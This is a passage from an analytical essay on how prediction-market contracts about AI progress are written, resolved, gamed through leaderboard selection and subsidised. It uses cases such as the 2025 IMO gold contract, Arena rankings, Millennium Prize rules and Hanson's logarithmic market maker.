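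This also cuts what an insider can earn. An engineer who knows the capability exists values the contract at 40 cents, so she expects to make at most 24.5 cents on each one she buys. Without a gap, the price would start at 30 cents and she could make up to 70 cents.

Readers also have to work backwards from the price to the chance that the capability exists. Someone who accepts the 40% and 5% figures will infer a 30% chance from a price of 15.5 cents. Someone who thinks the contract pays in only 30% of the cases where the capability exists will infer 42% from the same price. When the price jumps, the cause may be news about the test and not about AI.

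With better wording, the contract might pay in 90% of the cases with the capability and 2% of those without. The same change in belief would then move the price from 28 to 55 cents.

### The gold medal that paid nothing

The clearest case is a Polymarket contract on whether any AI would win a gold medal by the end of 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students with six very hard problems. Its rules named two outside challenges, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, as the resolution source. Struct's trading data page, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in volume for the contract.

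In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes as just enough for gold. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* noted that the medals were unofficial. More importantly for traders, neither company had won either of the named challenges. The IMO Grand Challenge called for solutions in a formal language that a computer can check, but both models wrote ordinary mathematical prose. The main AIMO prize requires a publicly shared model, and neither company had released its model. In the last trades on the contract, "yes" sold for a tenth of a cent.

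Other markets treated the same event differently. On Manifold, a play-money site, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* settled as "yes". A version of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* ended as "N/A", which cancels the bets, and a commenter explained that its criteria were not good enough for a market with prizes. Kalshi tied its contract to the same two challenges as Polymarket, but Kalshi's *IMOAI* at least describes the outcome of those challenges as the thing being traded, whereas Polymarket's title referred to a gold medal.

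An OpenAI employee who had seen the result and bought "yes" before the announcement would have been right about AI but would have lost her entire stake if she had held until settlement, while the money went to people who had read the rules closely.

Polymarket kept the rules for 2026. Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* shows "yes" selling for 82 cents in June. In July, official graders gave models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu perfect scores of 42 out of 42. By August the price was between 15 and 22 cents, according to a copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* The price fell by about 60 cents after AI did better than ever. The formula explains how that can happen. Once everybody knows that the capability exists, the price is the chance that the contract pays given that capability, and traders had started to doubt that the contract would pay. The exact prices mean little,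 since many of the June trades were for a few dollars and total volume had reached only $10,014 by August.

A gold medal is also an imperfect measure of AI's progress in mathematics. Epoch AI argued that the five problems the models solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already do, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. A payout on the contract would therefore have reflected the difficulty of that year's exam as much as any improvement in the models.

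### Leaderboards

The most popular AI contracts pay out according to a ranking of models. For June 2026 alone, Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June* records $5 million of trading by 7,380 people on Polymarket. The contract resolves using Arena, a site where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and which turns the votes into ratings. It pays out on the company whose model ranked highest at noon Eastern time on 30 June.

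The rules also require "style control" to be off. Style control is a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers, since visitors tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists. Polymarket ran a second contract with the correction on, described in Struct's *Which company has top AI model end of June style control on*. If a company's shares cost more in the contract without the correction, traders probably think part of its lead comes from presentation. Few people who see a headline about the "best AI model" will know there are two versions.

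Small changes in the rules can also change the winner. Under the October 2025 terms given in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, the company with the highest Arena score won, and ties were broken alphabetically. By June 2026, the contract used rank, then score, then alphabetical order. Google would have beaten xAI in an exact tie under either version.

Kalshi's contract on coding uses LiveBench, a benchmark that asks models the same questions and marks the answers automatically. The terms, set out in Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL*, apply to whichever date the exchange chooses, currently 31 December 2026. The contract pays on the company whose model has the highest "Coding Average" at 10:00 that morning, Eastern time. If two companies tie, a "yes" on either pays 50 cents, and if three tie, 33 cents. Kalshi ignores any later corrections by LiveBench. A model released on 30 December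 would count only if LiveBench had tested it by the next morning.

SUN MEDIA's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that in late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 85.99, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.94. Anthropic's contract on Kalshi cost nearly 60 cents. A panel of eight forecasters was much less confident in Anthropic, with a median of 35.0% for Anthropic and 36.7% for OpenAI. They also gave a 9.5% chance to a win by a company Kalshi had not listed, an outcome the market could hardly reflect.

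Kalshi listed nine companies, and all nine contracts pay nothing if another company comes first. That was a real possibility, because Abacus.AI, which was not listed, held fifth place with a score of 82.47, using a further-trained version of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Abacus.AI staff also helped create LiveBench, although Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model* notes that Kalshi bars employees of a resolution source from trading.

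The prices implied almost no chance that an unlisted company would win. In June, Solflare showed Anthropic at 62 cents, OpenAI at 31 and Google at 6, a total of 99. Betting on an unlisted winner meant buying "no" on every company. If the nine "yes" prices added up to 99 cents, the nine "no" contracts would cost $8.01 and pay $9 if an unlisted company won or $8 if a listed one did. That is a good bet for anyone who believes the 9.5%, but it takes nine trades, and a reader who looks at one company's price will not see it. A tenth contract on "any other company" would show the same information in a single price.

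### How to climb a leaderboard without a better model

A contract on a ranking tracks AI progress only if companies reach the top by building better models. Shivalika Singh and colleagues challenged that assumption in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They found that the Arena leaderboard had let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

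Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck in the voting gives each version's rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten will then score about 15 points above the true value on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points. Votes cast after the release would slowly remove that advantage, but not the advantage of a version that pleases Arena's visitors more without being more capable.

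Meta's case was of the second kind. An experimental version tuned for conversation took second place on Arena in April 2025, but the version Meta released ranked far lower when Arena tested it.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies received unequal amounts of data from the site. They estimated that OpenAI had received about 20% of all Arena data and Google about 19%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% combined. In one of their experiments, training on more Arena data doubled a model's win rate on a set of Arena-like questions.

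Arena disputed parts of the study. It had already tightened its policy after the Llama 4 episode to make its results easier to reproduce, and it offers the style correction. But private testing has continued and become part of its business. According to *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, by the investor-research site Sacra, Arena has run more than 300 tests of models before release and counts only votes cast before the visitor knows which model is which. Anonymous voting makes it harder to rig votes for a particular model, but it doesn't stop a company from testing many versions and submitting the one voters like most.

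A trader who knows how many private versions a company has tried can better predict the Arena ranking. Her trades then make the price a more accurate forecast of that ranking without making it more informative about AI.

### Fixed benchmarks

A contract on a score avoids comparisons between companies. One example, from Orrery's *Resolution Risk*, pays if the first accuracy figure posted on a named site for the next Claude Opus model is at least 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The contract traded at 27 cents, with $35.71 in trades in a day. Because the first posted figure decides the outcome, the result can depend on which settings the testers used.

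A contract also has to specify which version of a benchmark counts, because correcting errors in the answer key changes scores even when the models stay the same. The non-profit FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology conflicted with published research.

Errors in a benchmark can make a contract on a perfect score misleading. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2023, includes the question of when a model will get the maximum score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors. A model that knew every subject perfectly would lose points by answering some of those questions correctly. The most likely way to reach 100% is to memorise the answer key, so P(yes if absent) could be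 higher than P(yes if present). In that case, a price rise would be evidence against the capability. The list also includes a warning that GPT-4 may have seen benchmark questions during its training.

Even a benchmark without errors stops being useful once the best models score near the maximum. Every contract on a threshold below their scores trades near $1, and a much better model can't move the prices. The most informative threshold is one that traders think has roughly even odds of being reached, so someone has to keep adding new thresholds as models improve.

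The page a contract depends on can also disappear. Several questions on the 2023 list sent forecasters to a leaderboard on the website Papers with Code, which closed in July 2025. Kalshi prepares for this by keeping the power to choose a new resolution source after trading has begun, according to its 2022 filing with its regulator. A trader may then hold a contract on a different measurement from the one she bought. LiveBench poses a milder problem, because its staff regularly rewrite the questions to stop models from memorising the answers. That is fine for a contract on who ranks first, but it makes a contract on a fixed score hard to interpret.

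### Company announcements

Kalshi and Polymarket have both listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a certain date that it has achieved AGI. These contracts are easy to settle because people will notice if OpenAI makes the announcement, but they pay out based on whether OpenAI decides to use the term.

The decision has had commercial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified its declaration of AGI. A firm in that position may declare early to escape its obligations, or wait because the panel might reject the claim or regulators might be alarmed. Suppose it has a 20% chance of announcing AGI by the deadline if it has built it and a 10% chance if it hasn't. If traders raised their estimate of the chance that it has built AGI from 30% to 60%, the price would rise from 13 to 16 cents, a change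 that could occur by chance in an ordinary day's trading.

The best information on such a contract is the company's communications plan, which its executives and lawyers know. Much the same is true of contracts on release dates, which a laboratory can also choose.

### Proofs and prizes

Mathematics ought to be the easiest case, since a proof is either correct or not and a computer can often check it. But the choice of resolution source can remove this advantage. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the Millennium Prize Problems, and Kalshi's contracts on them pay only when Clay announces an award, so a correct proof alone does not resolve them. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gives the rules.

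The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) sets out a deliberately slow process. A solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed journal. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution. Clay may then appoint a committee of at least three people, at least two of them experts on the problem. The committee takes as long as it reasonably needs. Clay has the final say at every stage.

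On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called this a moment of "enormous historic significance", but kept to its "unhurried" process and defended it.

Because of the two-year wait, the proof could not win the prize before late November 2028 even if a journal had published it on the day it was announced. Kalshi's contracts on an award before 2027 and before 2028 therefore cannot pay out on it, however important the result is. The contract on an award before 2029 could, but only if a journal publishes the proof by the end of this month and Clay decides almost as soon as the two years are over.

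The prices looked odd even before the proof. In June 2026, a contract on Clay making an award before 2028 traded at 13 cents, although Clay's rules required a journal to have published the winning solution by the end of 2025. Traders either expected Clay to relax its rules or had not read them.

The contract's wording and Clay's rules also differ on what counts as a solution. Kalshi requires a positive proof of the problem as originally stated and excludes a disproof. For two of the problems, P versus NP and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, Clay will evaluate a resolution in either direction for the full prize. Clay acknowledged claims of a Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. If Clay awarded that prize for showing that the equations break down, holders on both sides of Kalshi's contract could argue that they should be paid.

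Polymarket's version for 2025, recorded in Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025*, also paid if Clay announced that someone had solved one of the problems, even without giving an award. That narrows the gap, but if the same contract were open today, traders could argue for weeks about whether Clay's December statement amounts to saying the Riemann hypothesis is solved. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* accepts a peer-reviewed paper or an officially accepted submission to Clay, although Clay does not take submissions. It also requires evidence that an AI produced the proof, which no proof checker can supply.

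Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* is much better designed. The question depends on when a proof becomes public, and the person settling it can wait past the deadline for mathematicians to decide whether the proof is valid.

Formal proofs can be checked quickly. Before trading starts, an exchange could publish the exact statement in a proof-checking language such as Lean, name the version of the checker, and list the axioms that a proof may use. The contract would pay if somebody posted a file that passed before the deadline. Human judgement would be needed only at the beginning, when experts check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem. P(yes if present) would be high, since whoever finds a proof has a strong incentive to formalise and post it, and P(yes if absent) would be close to zero.

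### When people have to settle the question

Most contracts need someone to apply the rules to the facts. On Kalshi, one employee enters the outcome and a second decides independently, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. An AI agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude, then checks whether the two answers match its own. People make the decision, and harder cases go to senior staff. Harrison also looks for ambiguities in draft contracts. Kalshi's *Contract Draft Bug Bounty Program* pays outsiders who find faults in drafts, such as a contract on New York City's temperature that names a weather station in New York, Texas.

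Careful drafting has not prevented disputes. Kalshi listed a contract on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi settled the contract as "no".

A month later, the rapper Cardi B appeared in the Super Bowl halftime show without clearly performing. Polymarket paid out on the wager that she would perform, while Kalshi called the outcome ambiguous (Cohen 2026, *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*). Kalshi eventually paid 74 cents to one side and 26 cents to the other, according to the law firm Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*. At least one trader complained to the federal regulator. Kalshi's rules let it settle at the last traded price if it cannot determine an outcome, and DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* found no independent body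 to which traders could appeal. AI contracts are full of words that would cause the same trouble, such as "achieve", "release" and "autonomously".

If traders expect a contract to settle at its last price, they are no longer betting only on the event, and anyone who moves the price just before trading stops can change everyone's payout.

Polymarket leaves disputed questions to the holders of a digital token called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and puts up a deposit, and the outcome stands if nobody objects within about two hours. An objector must also put up a deposit, and a second objection sends the question to a vote. Holders who have staked more tokens have more weight. Voters who side with the majority earn rewards and the others lose some of their stake, so each voter has an incentive to vote as they expect the rest to. That works well if the obvious answer is true. In March 2025,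 a contract worth about $7 million on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States settled as "yes" before they had signed anything, and a single large holder had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

Neither exchange routinely uses technical experts, though many AI questions call for them. The 2023 list of AI safety questions proposes a "resolution council" that would give its best estimate where no published source exists, for example of how much computing power went into the largest training run, or what share of all working hours people spend overseeing AI models. This makes far more questions tradable. But the contract then pays according to the council's estimate, and the council may know less than some traders. If an engineer knows that her laboratory's training run was twice as large as outsiders think, she can profit from that knowledge only if the council will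 also find out. If it won't, she should bet on the outsiders' figure, and her trades will push the price towards it.

The list's compilers remarked that using a council to settle the question of how much extinction risk comes from the first very large training run "defeats the point a bit", because the council might know no more than the forecasters.

### Questions nobody can check

Nobody will ever observe the answers to some of the most important questions. For example, nobody can rerun last year without AI to check whether it caused more than half of a laboratory's speed-up. METR reached no definite answer to a similar question even with an inside look at Anthropic.

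Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a market that pays traders without knowing the answer. It settles on its own final price. It works like this:

1. The market opens at a price that everybody accepts as the starting probability.
2. Traders with private clues arrive one at a time and change the price, as Ana and Ben did.
3. After each trade, a random draw may end the market, so nobody knows who will be last.
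4. When the market ends, the final price *r* takes the place of the answer. A trader who moved the price from *y* to *z* receives *r* ln(*z*/*y*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *z*)/(1 − *y*)), multiplied by a fixed stake.
5. The last few traders get a flat fee, because too few people come after them to judge their prices.

The final price can be used in place of the true answer because the last trader has seen everyone's clues, provided the others were honest. Suppose a trader with a stake of $100 moves the price from 50 to 70 cents. She receives about $25 if the market finishes at 90 cents and pays about $34 if it finishes at 20.

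A trader could also influence the final price, which may give her a reason to lie. Suppose the market stands at 90 cents and each trader's clue points the right way 70% of the time. If her clue points to "yes", her honest price is 95.5 cents, which earns her $2.03 on average. If only one more trader is coming, she can earn more by posting 79.4 cents, as if her clue had pointed to "no". The next trader believes her, the market finishes at about 81 cents on average, and she makes $3.42. With three more traders to come, their clues move the price back up enough that the lie earns her only 77 cents. With a very large number to come, she would lose $8.67. This is why the last few traders get a fee and everyone else must have enough traders after them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying.

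The proof needs strong assumptions. Traders must start with the same beliefs, know how reliable everyone's clues are, and have clues that are independent of one another given the true answer. People who follow AI mostly read the same reports and try the same models, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If they all trust one misleading report, the final price will be wrong, and the traders who moved it there will be rewarded.

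Honest trading isn't the only stable outcome, either. If everyone expects later traders to leave the price alone, moving it can only lose money, so the price stays where it opened. If somebody will be able to check the answer to a question within a few years, even a flawed check seems safer. For the causal question about the speed-up, the realistic alternative is a panel, which would have to rely on much the same evidence as the traders.

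### Testing the four criteria

Empiricrafting proposes that a workable contract needs four things. *Verifiability* means that people can objectively check the outcome. *Stability* means that someone will keep publishing the data and measuring it in the same way. *Robustness to gaming* means that a trader can't easily change the result, and *attention* means that enough people care to trade. Here is how the contracts above do:

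| Contract | Verifiability | Stability | Robustness to gaming | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of Arena | Good, at a fixed minute | Fair: the ranking rule changed within a year | Poor: companies pick their best version | $5 million in one month |
| Top of LiveBench coding | Good | Fair: staff rewrite the questions | Fair | A bid near 60 cents for the leader, none for three of the nine firms |
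| 55% on Humanity's Last Exam | Good | Poor if staff correct the answers | Fair: models may have seen the questions | $36 in a day |
| OpenAI declares AGI | Fair: people may dispute the words | Poor: one company decides | Very poor | Likely to be high |
| Gold at the 2025 IMO | Good on the rules, poor on the title | Good | Good | $1 million |
| Millennium Prize | Good | Very good | Very good | $50,000 on Polymarket in 2025 |
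| Lean file for a stated theorem | Very good | Good if the version is fixed | Very good | Unknown |

The criteria do identify real problems. Empiricrafting counts anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure as unstable, which rules out a declaration of AGI. The criteria also count against one of Empiricrafting's own suggestions, a contract on Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar house. No official body runs that test, so someone would have to set it up and keep it running until the contract expired.

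But the olympiad and Millennium Prize contracts do well on all four criteria except perhaps attention, and they had some of the widest gaps. The Millennium contract scores well because it depends on a careful institution, but that institution decides slowly, which makes the contract uninformative. Empiricrafting prefers large official statistics such as employment by occupation, which no trader can manipulate, and accepts that they don't show how much of a change AI caused. That is a sensible choice for forecasting jobs, but it would leave a wide gap for anyone trying to forecast AI, even though the data are reliable.

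A useful fifth criterion is that a contract's chance of paying should depend heavily on whether the capability exists. Before listing the contract, its writer can spend a few minutes estimating that chance in both cases. If the two estimates are close, an insider has little reason to trade and a reader can learn little from the price. For the olympiad contract, the writer would have had to ask how a closed laboratory with a gold-medal model could win a prize reserved for open ones.

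## Thin markets and who pays for information

A contract can track an AI capability closely and still have an uninformative price if hardly anyone trades it. On the contract about Claude Opus and Humanity's Last Exam, traders exchanged about $36 in a day. An engineer who knew the score could have earned very little by trading on it, and other people had little financial reason to spend a week estimating it.

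### Why somebody has to lose money

Suppose it costs $1,000 to test whether a model will pass a benchmark. If the market price already reflected the answer, a trader who paid for the tests could not earn the money back, so nobody would pay. But then the price would not reflect the answer, and the tests would be worth paying for. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) concluded from this paradox that prices cannot be perfectly informative when information costs money.

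In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, traders buy an asset whose return has two parts, only one of which they can learn in advance, by paying a fee. Traders who pay the fee buy more after good news, which raises the price. The others try to infer the news from the price but can do so only partly, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and a high price may just mean that little of it is for sale. Informed traders therefore keep some of their advantage, and more people pay the fee until the advantage is only just worth it.

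Adding noise makes information more profitable, so more traders pay the fee, and the price ends up exactly as informative as before. Only the cost of the information, its quality and traders' willingness to take risks affect how informative the price is.

That result depends on a large population, in which the informed share can be as small as necessary. A contract with a few dozen traders needs at least one informed trader, and the others may not lose enough to cover her costs. The 2026 contract on an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad had $10,014 of trading by August. Even if casual traders lost a tenth of that, the traders who had done research would share about $1,000.

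Informed traders profit from other traders' losses, which usually come from gamblers and people buying insurance. But few firms want insurance against AI yet, and gamblers mostly prefer sport. Asterisk counted $25 million in AI markets, about a tenth of the $238 million that traders bet on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve.

Most of the money in AI prediction markets goes to contracts about which company leads a ranking. An article in Asterisk argues that these contracts are not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation, and that the exchanges list them to serve bettors.

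Public importance does not seem to attract money by itself. Kalshi opened in July 2021 with weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of $8,000 each. One contract, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000, stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and settled as "yes".

Once a market is thin, it tends to stay thin. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, describe a "chicken and egg" problem in which people stay away because others do. Traders also have a reason not to post offers, since an offer reveals what they think and will probably find no taker. The gap between the best offers to buy and sell also widens. If the best offer to buy is 40 cents and the best offer to sell is 60, a trader who values the contract at 55 cents has no reason to accept either, and a reader learns only that the price is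 somewhere in between.

### Hanson's automatic market maker

A sponsor who wants the information can choose to lose money to traders. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposes a program that acts as a market maker when there are many traders and still rewards an accurate forecast when there is only one. The sponsor knows the largest possible loss in advance.

The program keeps count of the "yes" and "no" contracts that traders hold, *q*Y and *q*N, and applies a *cost function*:

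C = *b* ln(e^(*q*Y/*b*) + e^(*q*N/*b*))

A trader who wants more contracts pays the amount by which her purchase raises C. The price of a very small purchase of "yes" is therefore the slope of C with respect to *q*Y:

*p* = e^(*q*Y/*b*) / (e^(*q*Y/*b*) + e^(*q*N/*b*))

With no contracts sold, both exponentials equal 1 and the price is 50 cents. Buying "yes" raises it towards $1 without ever reaching it. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how many contracts it takes to move the price. Moving it from 50 cents to *p* takes *b* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) contracts.

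The cost function keeps the program's loss below *b* ln 2. C starts at *b* ln 2, so by the end of trading the program has collected C − *b* ln 2. If the event happens, the program must pay out *q*Y. C is always greater than *q*Y because the logarithm includes a second, positive term, so the program has collected more than *q*Y − *b* ln 2 and loses less than *b* ln 2. The same reasoning applies if the event doesn't happen.

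With *b* = $10,000, the sponsor can lose at most $6,931, no matter how many people trade or how much they know. Hanson (2007) explains in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that each trader takes over the previous trader's position, so the payments in the middle cancel and only the opening and final prices affect the sponsor's loss.

A trader who moved the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ gains *b* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the event happens. Otherwise she loses the *b* ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₁)) she paid for her contracts. The table gives examples with *b* = $10,000 for a trader whose new price is the true probability.

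| Price move | Cost of the contracts | Profit if the event happens | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | $2,231 | $1,823 | $201 |
| 50 to 70 cents | $5,108 | $3,365 | $823 |
| 50 to 90 cents | $16,094 | $5,878 | $3,681 |
| 50 to 99 cents | $39,120 | $6,831 | $6,371 |
| 90 to 95 cents | $6,931 | $541 | $167 |

A trader whose evidence justifies moving the price 40 points expects to earn about 18 times as much as one whose evidence justifies a ten-point move. To make the larger trade, she needs $16,094 in cash, which she can't use for anything else until the contract settles.

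### What the subsidy buys

If a 40-hour week of research moves a trader's probability estimate from 50% to 90%, her expected profit of $3,681 comes to $92 an hour, which might satisfy a graduate student. A specialist who charges $150 an hour would want $6,000. That requires a *b* of about $16,300, and the sponsor could lose up to $11,300.

Those figures assume that the research succeeds. If it has a one in three chance of producing such strong evidence, and otherwise leaves her estimate at 50%, the expected profit falls to $1,227, or $31 an hour. A second specialist who does the same work but comes to the market a day later finds the price already at 90 cents and earns nothing.

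An engineer who already knows the answer has no research to pay for, so a subsidy of a few thousand dollars could attract her, leaving aside the legal and professional risks of trading. The same subsidy buys much more information from insiders than from researchers.

A Metaculus employee told Empiricrafting's readers that Metaculus's labour tournament awards $30,000 of its $35,000 prize pool for accuracy and the rest for good comments. It also pays a team of professional forecasters. The $30,000 would cover the largest possible loss on four contracts with *b* = $10,000.

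A sponsor pays nothing if nobody moves the price, and makes money if traders move it the wrong way. If they push it to 90 cents and the event doesn't happen, the sponsor keeps $16,094. In *Prediction Markets “Fail” To Mooch*, Hanson calls this kind of arrangement an "information prize" and contrasts it with the more popular hope that hobbyists will answer hard questions for fun.

The opening price also affects how much the sponsor pays. Hanson shows that a sponsor minimises her expected cost by opening at her own probability estimate. If her estimate is 10% and *b* = $10,000, she expects to pay at most $3,251. But her worst-case loss rises to $23,026, because traders can buy "yes" cheaply and the event may happen.

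The program pays traders for information about whether the contract will pay out, so a subsidy cannot fix a measurement gap. The contract from the previous section pays out in 40% of cases where a capability exists and 5% of cases where it doesn't, and it opens at 15.5 cents. An engineer who knows the capability exists moves the price to 40 cents and expects to earn $1,738. With no gap, the contract would open at 30 cents and she would earn about $12,000 by moving the price close to $1.

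Contracts with several outcomes can share one subsidy. Chen and Pennock give the market maker's largest possible loss as *b* ln *N* for *N* outcomes that start out equally likely. With *b* set to $10,000, a market on nine AI companies plus "any other company" could lose at most $23,026. Ten separate yes-or-no markets that opened at 10 cents each could lose up to $32,508 in total. The shared market keeps the ten prices adding up to $1, so a trader can bet on an unlisted winner with one trade instead of nine.

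A single market can also cover questions that interact. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, and one market on all of them would cost at most $69,315, the same maximum as ten separate markets on the individual facts. Traders could then bet on any combination, including one that avoids the deadlocks between Ana and Ben. However, Hanson notes that updating the prices can become computationally intractable as the number of combinations grows.

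### Order books and liquidity rewards

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so other traders have to supply the offers. Anyone who posts an offer to sell at 55 cents risks selling to someone who knows that the contract is worth 90 cents. Market makers protect themselves by offering worse prices or smaller amounts, whereas Hanson's program is designed to take such losses.

The exchanges can instead pay people to post offers. Polymarket gives daily *liquidity rewards* to traders who keep competitive offers open, and *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) refers to a similar programme at Kalshi. These payments make trading cheaper for everybody, including informed traders. But traders receive them for keeping offers open, whether or not the price becomes more accurate. A market maker can also withdraw just before a model launch, when an insider would most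 want to trade.

An active Polymarket trader tried to raise $55,000 to fund ten AI contracts at $30 a day each for six months. The exchange was then paying $5 a day on its contract about an olympiad gold medal in 2025, and there were few offers to trade against. The trader argued that professional traders ignore a thin market even when its price looks wrong, because they can't buy enough to make the market worth their attention. The proposed $5,500 per contract would also have covered the largest possible loss of a Hanson market maker with a *b* of about $7,900.

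Polymarket had no formal process for outside sponsors then, but has since added one. A sponsor deposits money in a contract, and the money goes to traders who narrow the gap between buying and selling prices or add to the amounts on offer. Empiricrafting proposes that AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists use it, and says Kalshi may soon offer something similar. Nobody knows how much money this would take, and the proposal says so.

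Laboratories have the money to sponsor these markets and a strong interest in the answers. But they also hold much of the private information, so a laboratory could end up paying outsiders to guess what its own staff know. A donor with no models of its own seems a better sponsor for capability questions. Laboratories' money would be more useful on contracts about jobs, where they know little more than anyone else.

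### Markets with three traders

Subsidies bring in a few more traders, but many AI questions will never attract many. Healy, Ledyard and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction Market Alternatives for Complex Environments*, compared four methods of combining what members of a small group know. They put Caltech undergraduates in groups of three, and every group used two of the methods for eight periods each.

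In the simple version, the experimenters secretly chose one of two coins, which came up heads 20% or 40% of the time. Each student saw two to four flips of the chosen coin, and the group predicted another flip. In the complex version, the group predicted three related coins at once, which gave eight possible outcomes and eight contracts.

The four methods were:

- Ordinary trading through offers to buy and sell.
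- Hanson's logarithmic rule.
- A betting pool like those at racetracks, where the winners share the money.
- A repeated poll, in which everyone stated probabilities, saw the average and revised, five times in all. Everybody received the same payment, which depended on the accuracy of the final average.

The error in the table is the average distance between the group's final probabilities and the probabilities implied by all the students' flips combined, so zero means they match exactly.

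| Method | Error, two outcomes | Error, eight outcomes | Periods that beat the starting odds, eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trading | 0.262 | 0.696 | 0% |
| Logarithmic rule | 0.419 | 0.527 | 25% |
| Betting pool | 0.295 | 0.605 | 4% |
| Repeated poll | 0.266 | 0.418 | 31% |

Ordinary trading did about as well as the poll when there were two outcomes, but with eight it never beat the odds that students could have worked out before seeing any flips. The poll's lead over ordinary trading was statistically significant, but its lead over the logarithmic rule was not. The published version, *Prediction Markets*, also concludes that the poll does better than ordinary trading when information is complex.

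Healy and colleagues suggest several reasons. With eight contracts, students' attention was spread thin. The two busiest contracts took 46% of the trades and the two quietest took 8%. Students mispriced even an outcome whose probability was 32% regardless of what anyone had seen. They also had reasons to mislead each other when trading. Under ordinary trading, 14 students moved a price away from the right answer before moving it back, compared with three in the poll. Averaging in the poll reduced the effect of one confused person, who could ruin the result under the logarithmic rule by moving last.

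The logarithmic rule did worst on the simple question, which is a reason for caution about using it to subsidise a single yes-or-no contract for a handful of people. The evidence is only 32 periods per method, with students new to all the methods. But a contract on an obscure benchmark might also be traded by just three people who each know something different.

The students got their flips free, and the poll's advantage may shrink when forecasters have to work or pay for their information. In a poll that pays everyone equally, someone who spends a week on research earns the same as someone who copies the average, so the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox applies again. A poll therefore suits a panel whose members already know something or receive a salary for finding out, while a subsidised market suits strangers because it pays the person who changed the price.

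Atanasov (2017) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison, covering two seasons of a forecasting tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of people's forecasts. But polls of teams did better than the market once statisticians gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or under-confidence. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long-running questions, the stage many questions about AI timelines are at now.

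### Does more volume make prices more accurate?

The chief executives of Kalshi and Polymarket present their markets' size as a reason to trust them. An Asterisk article tested this on both exchanges' markets from January 2024 to March 2026, comparing prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. Higher volume was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets, the relationship was not statistically significant.

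The author suspects that popular short markets attract people who know little about the subject, or that a few people account for most of the money in them. Among the 6,797 markets judged potentially useful, accuracy stopped improving in early 2025, and their median volume has been falling.

Comparisons between exchanges also give the claim little support. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 American elections. Kalshi's prices predicted the outcome better than chance in 78% of cases and Polymarket's in 67%, although Polymarket had the most trading. PredictIt did best, although it was the smallest exchange and limited how much each person could bet. However, the exchanges listed different questions, and some were probably easier than others.

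Volume is also a poor measure of how many people are trading. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites an estimate that a quarter of Polymarket's lifetime volume looks like wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with accomplices.

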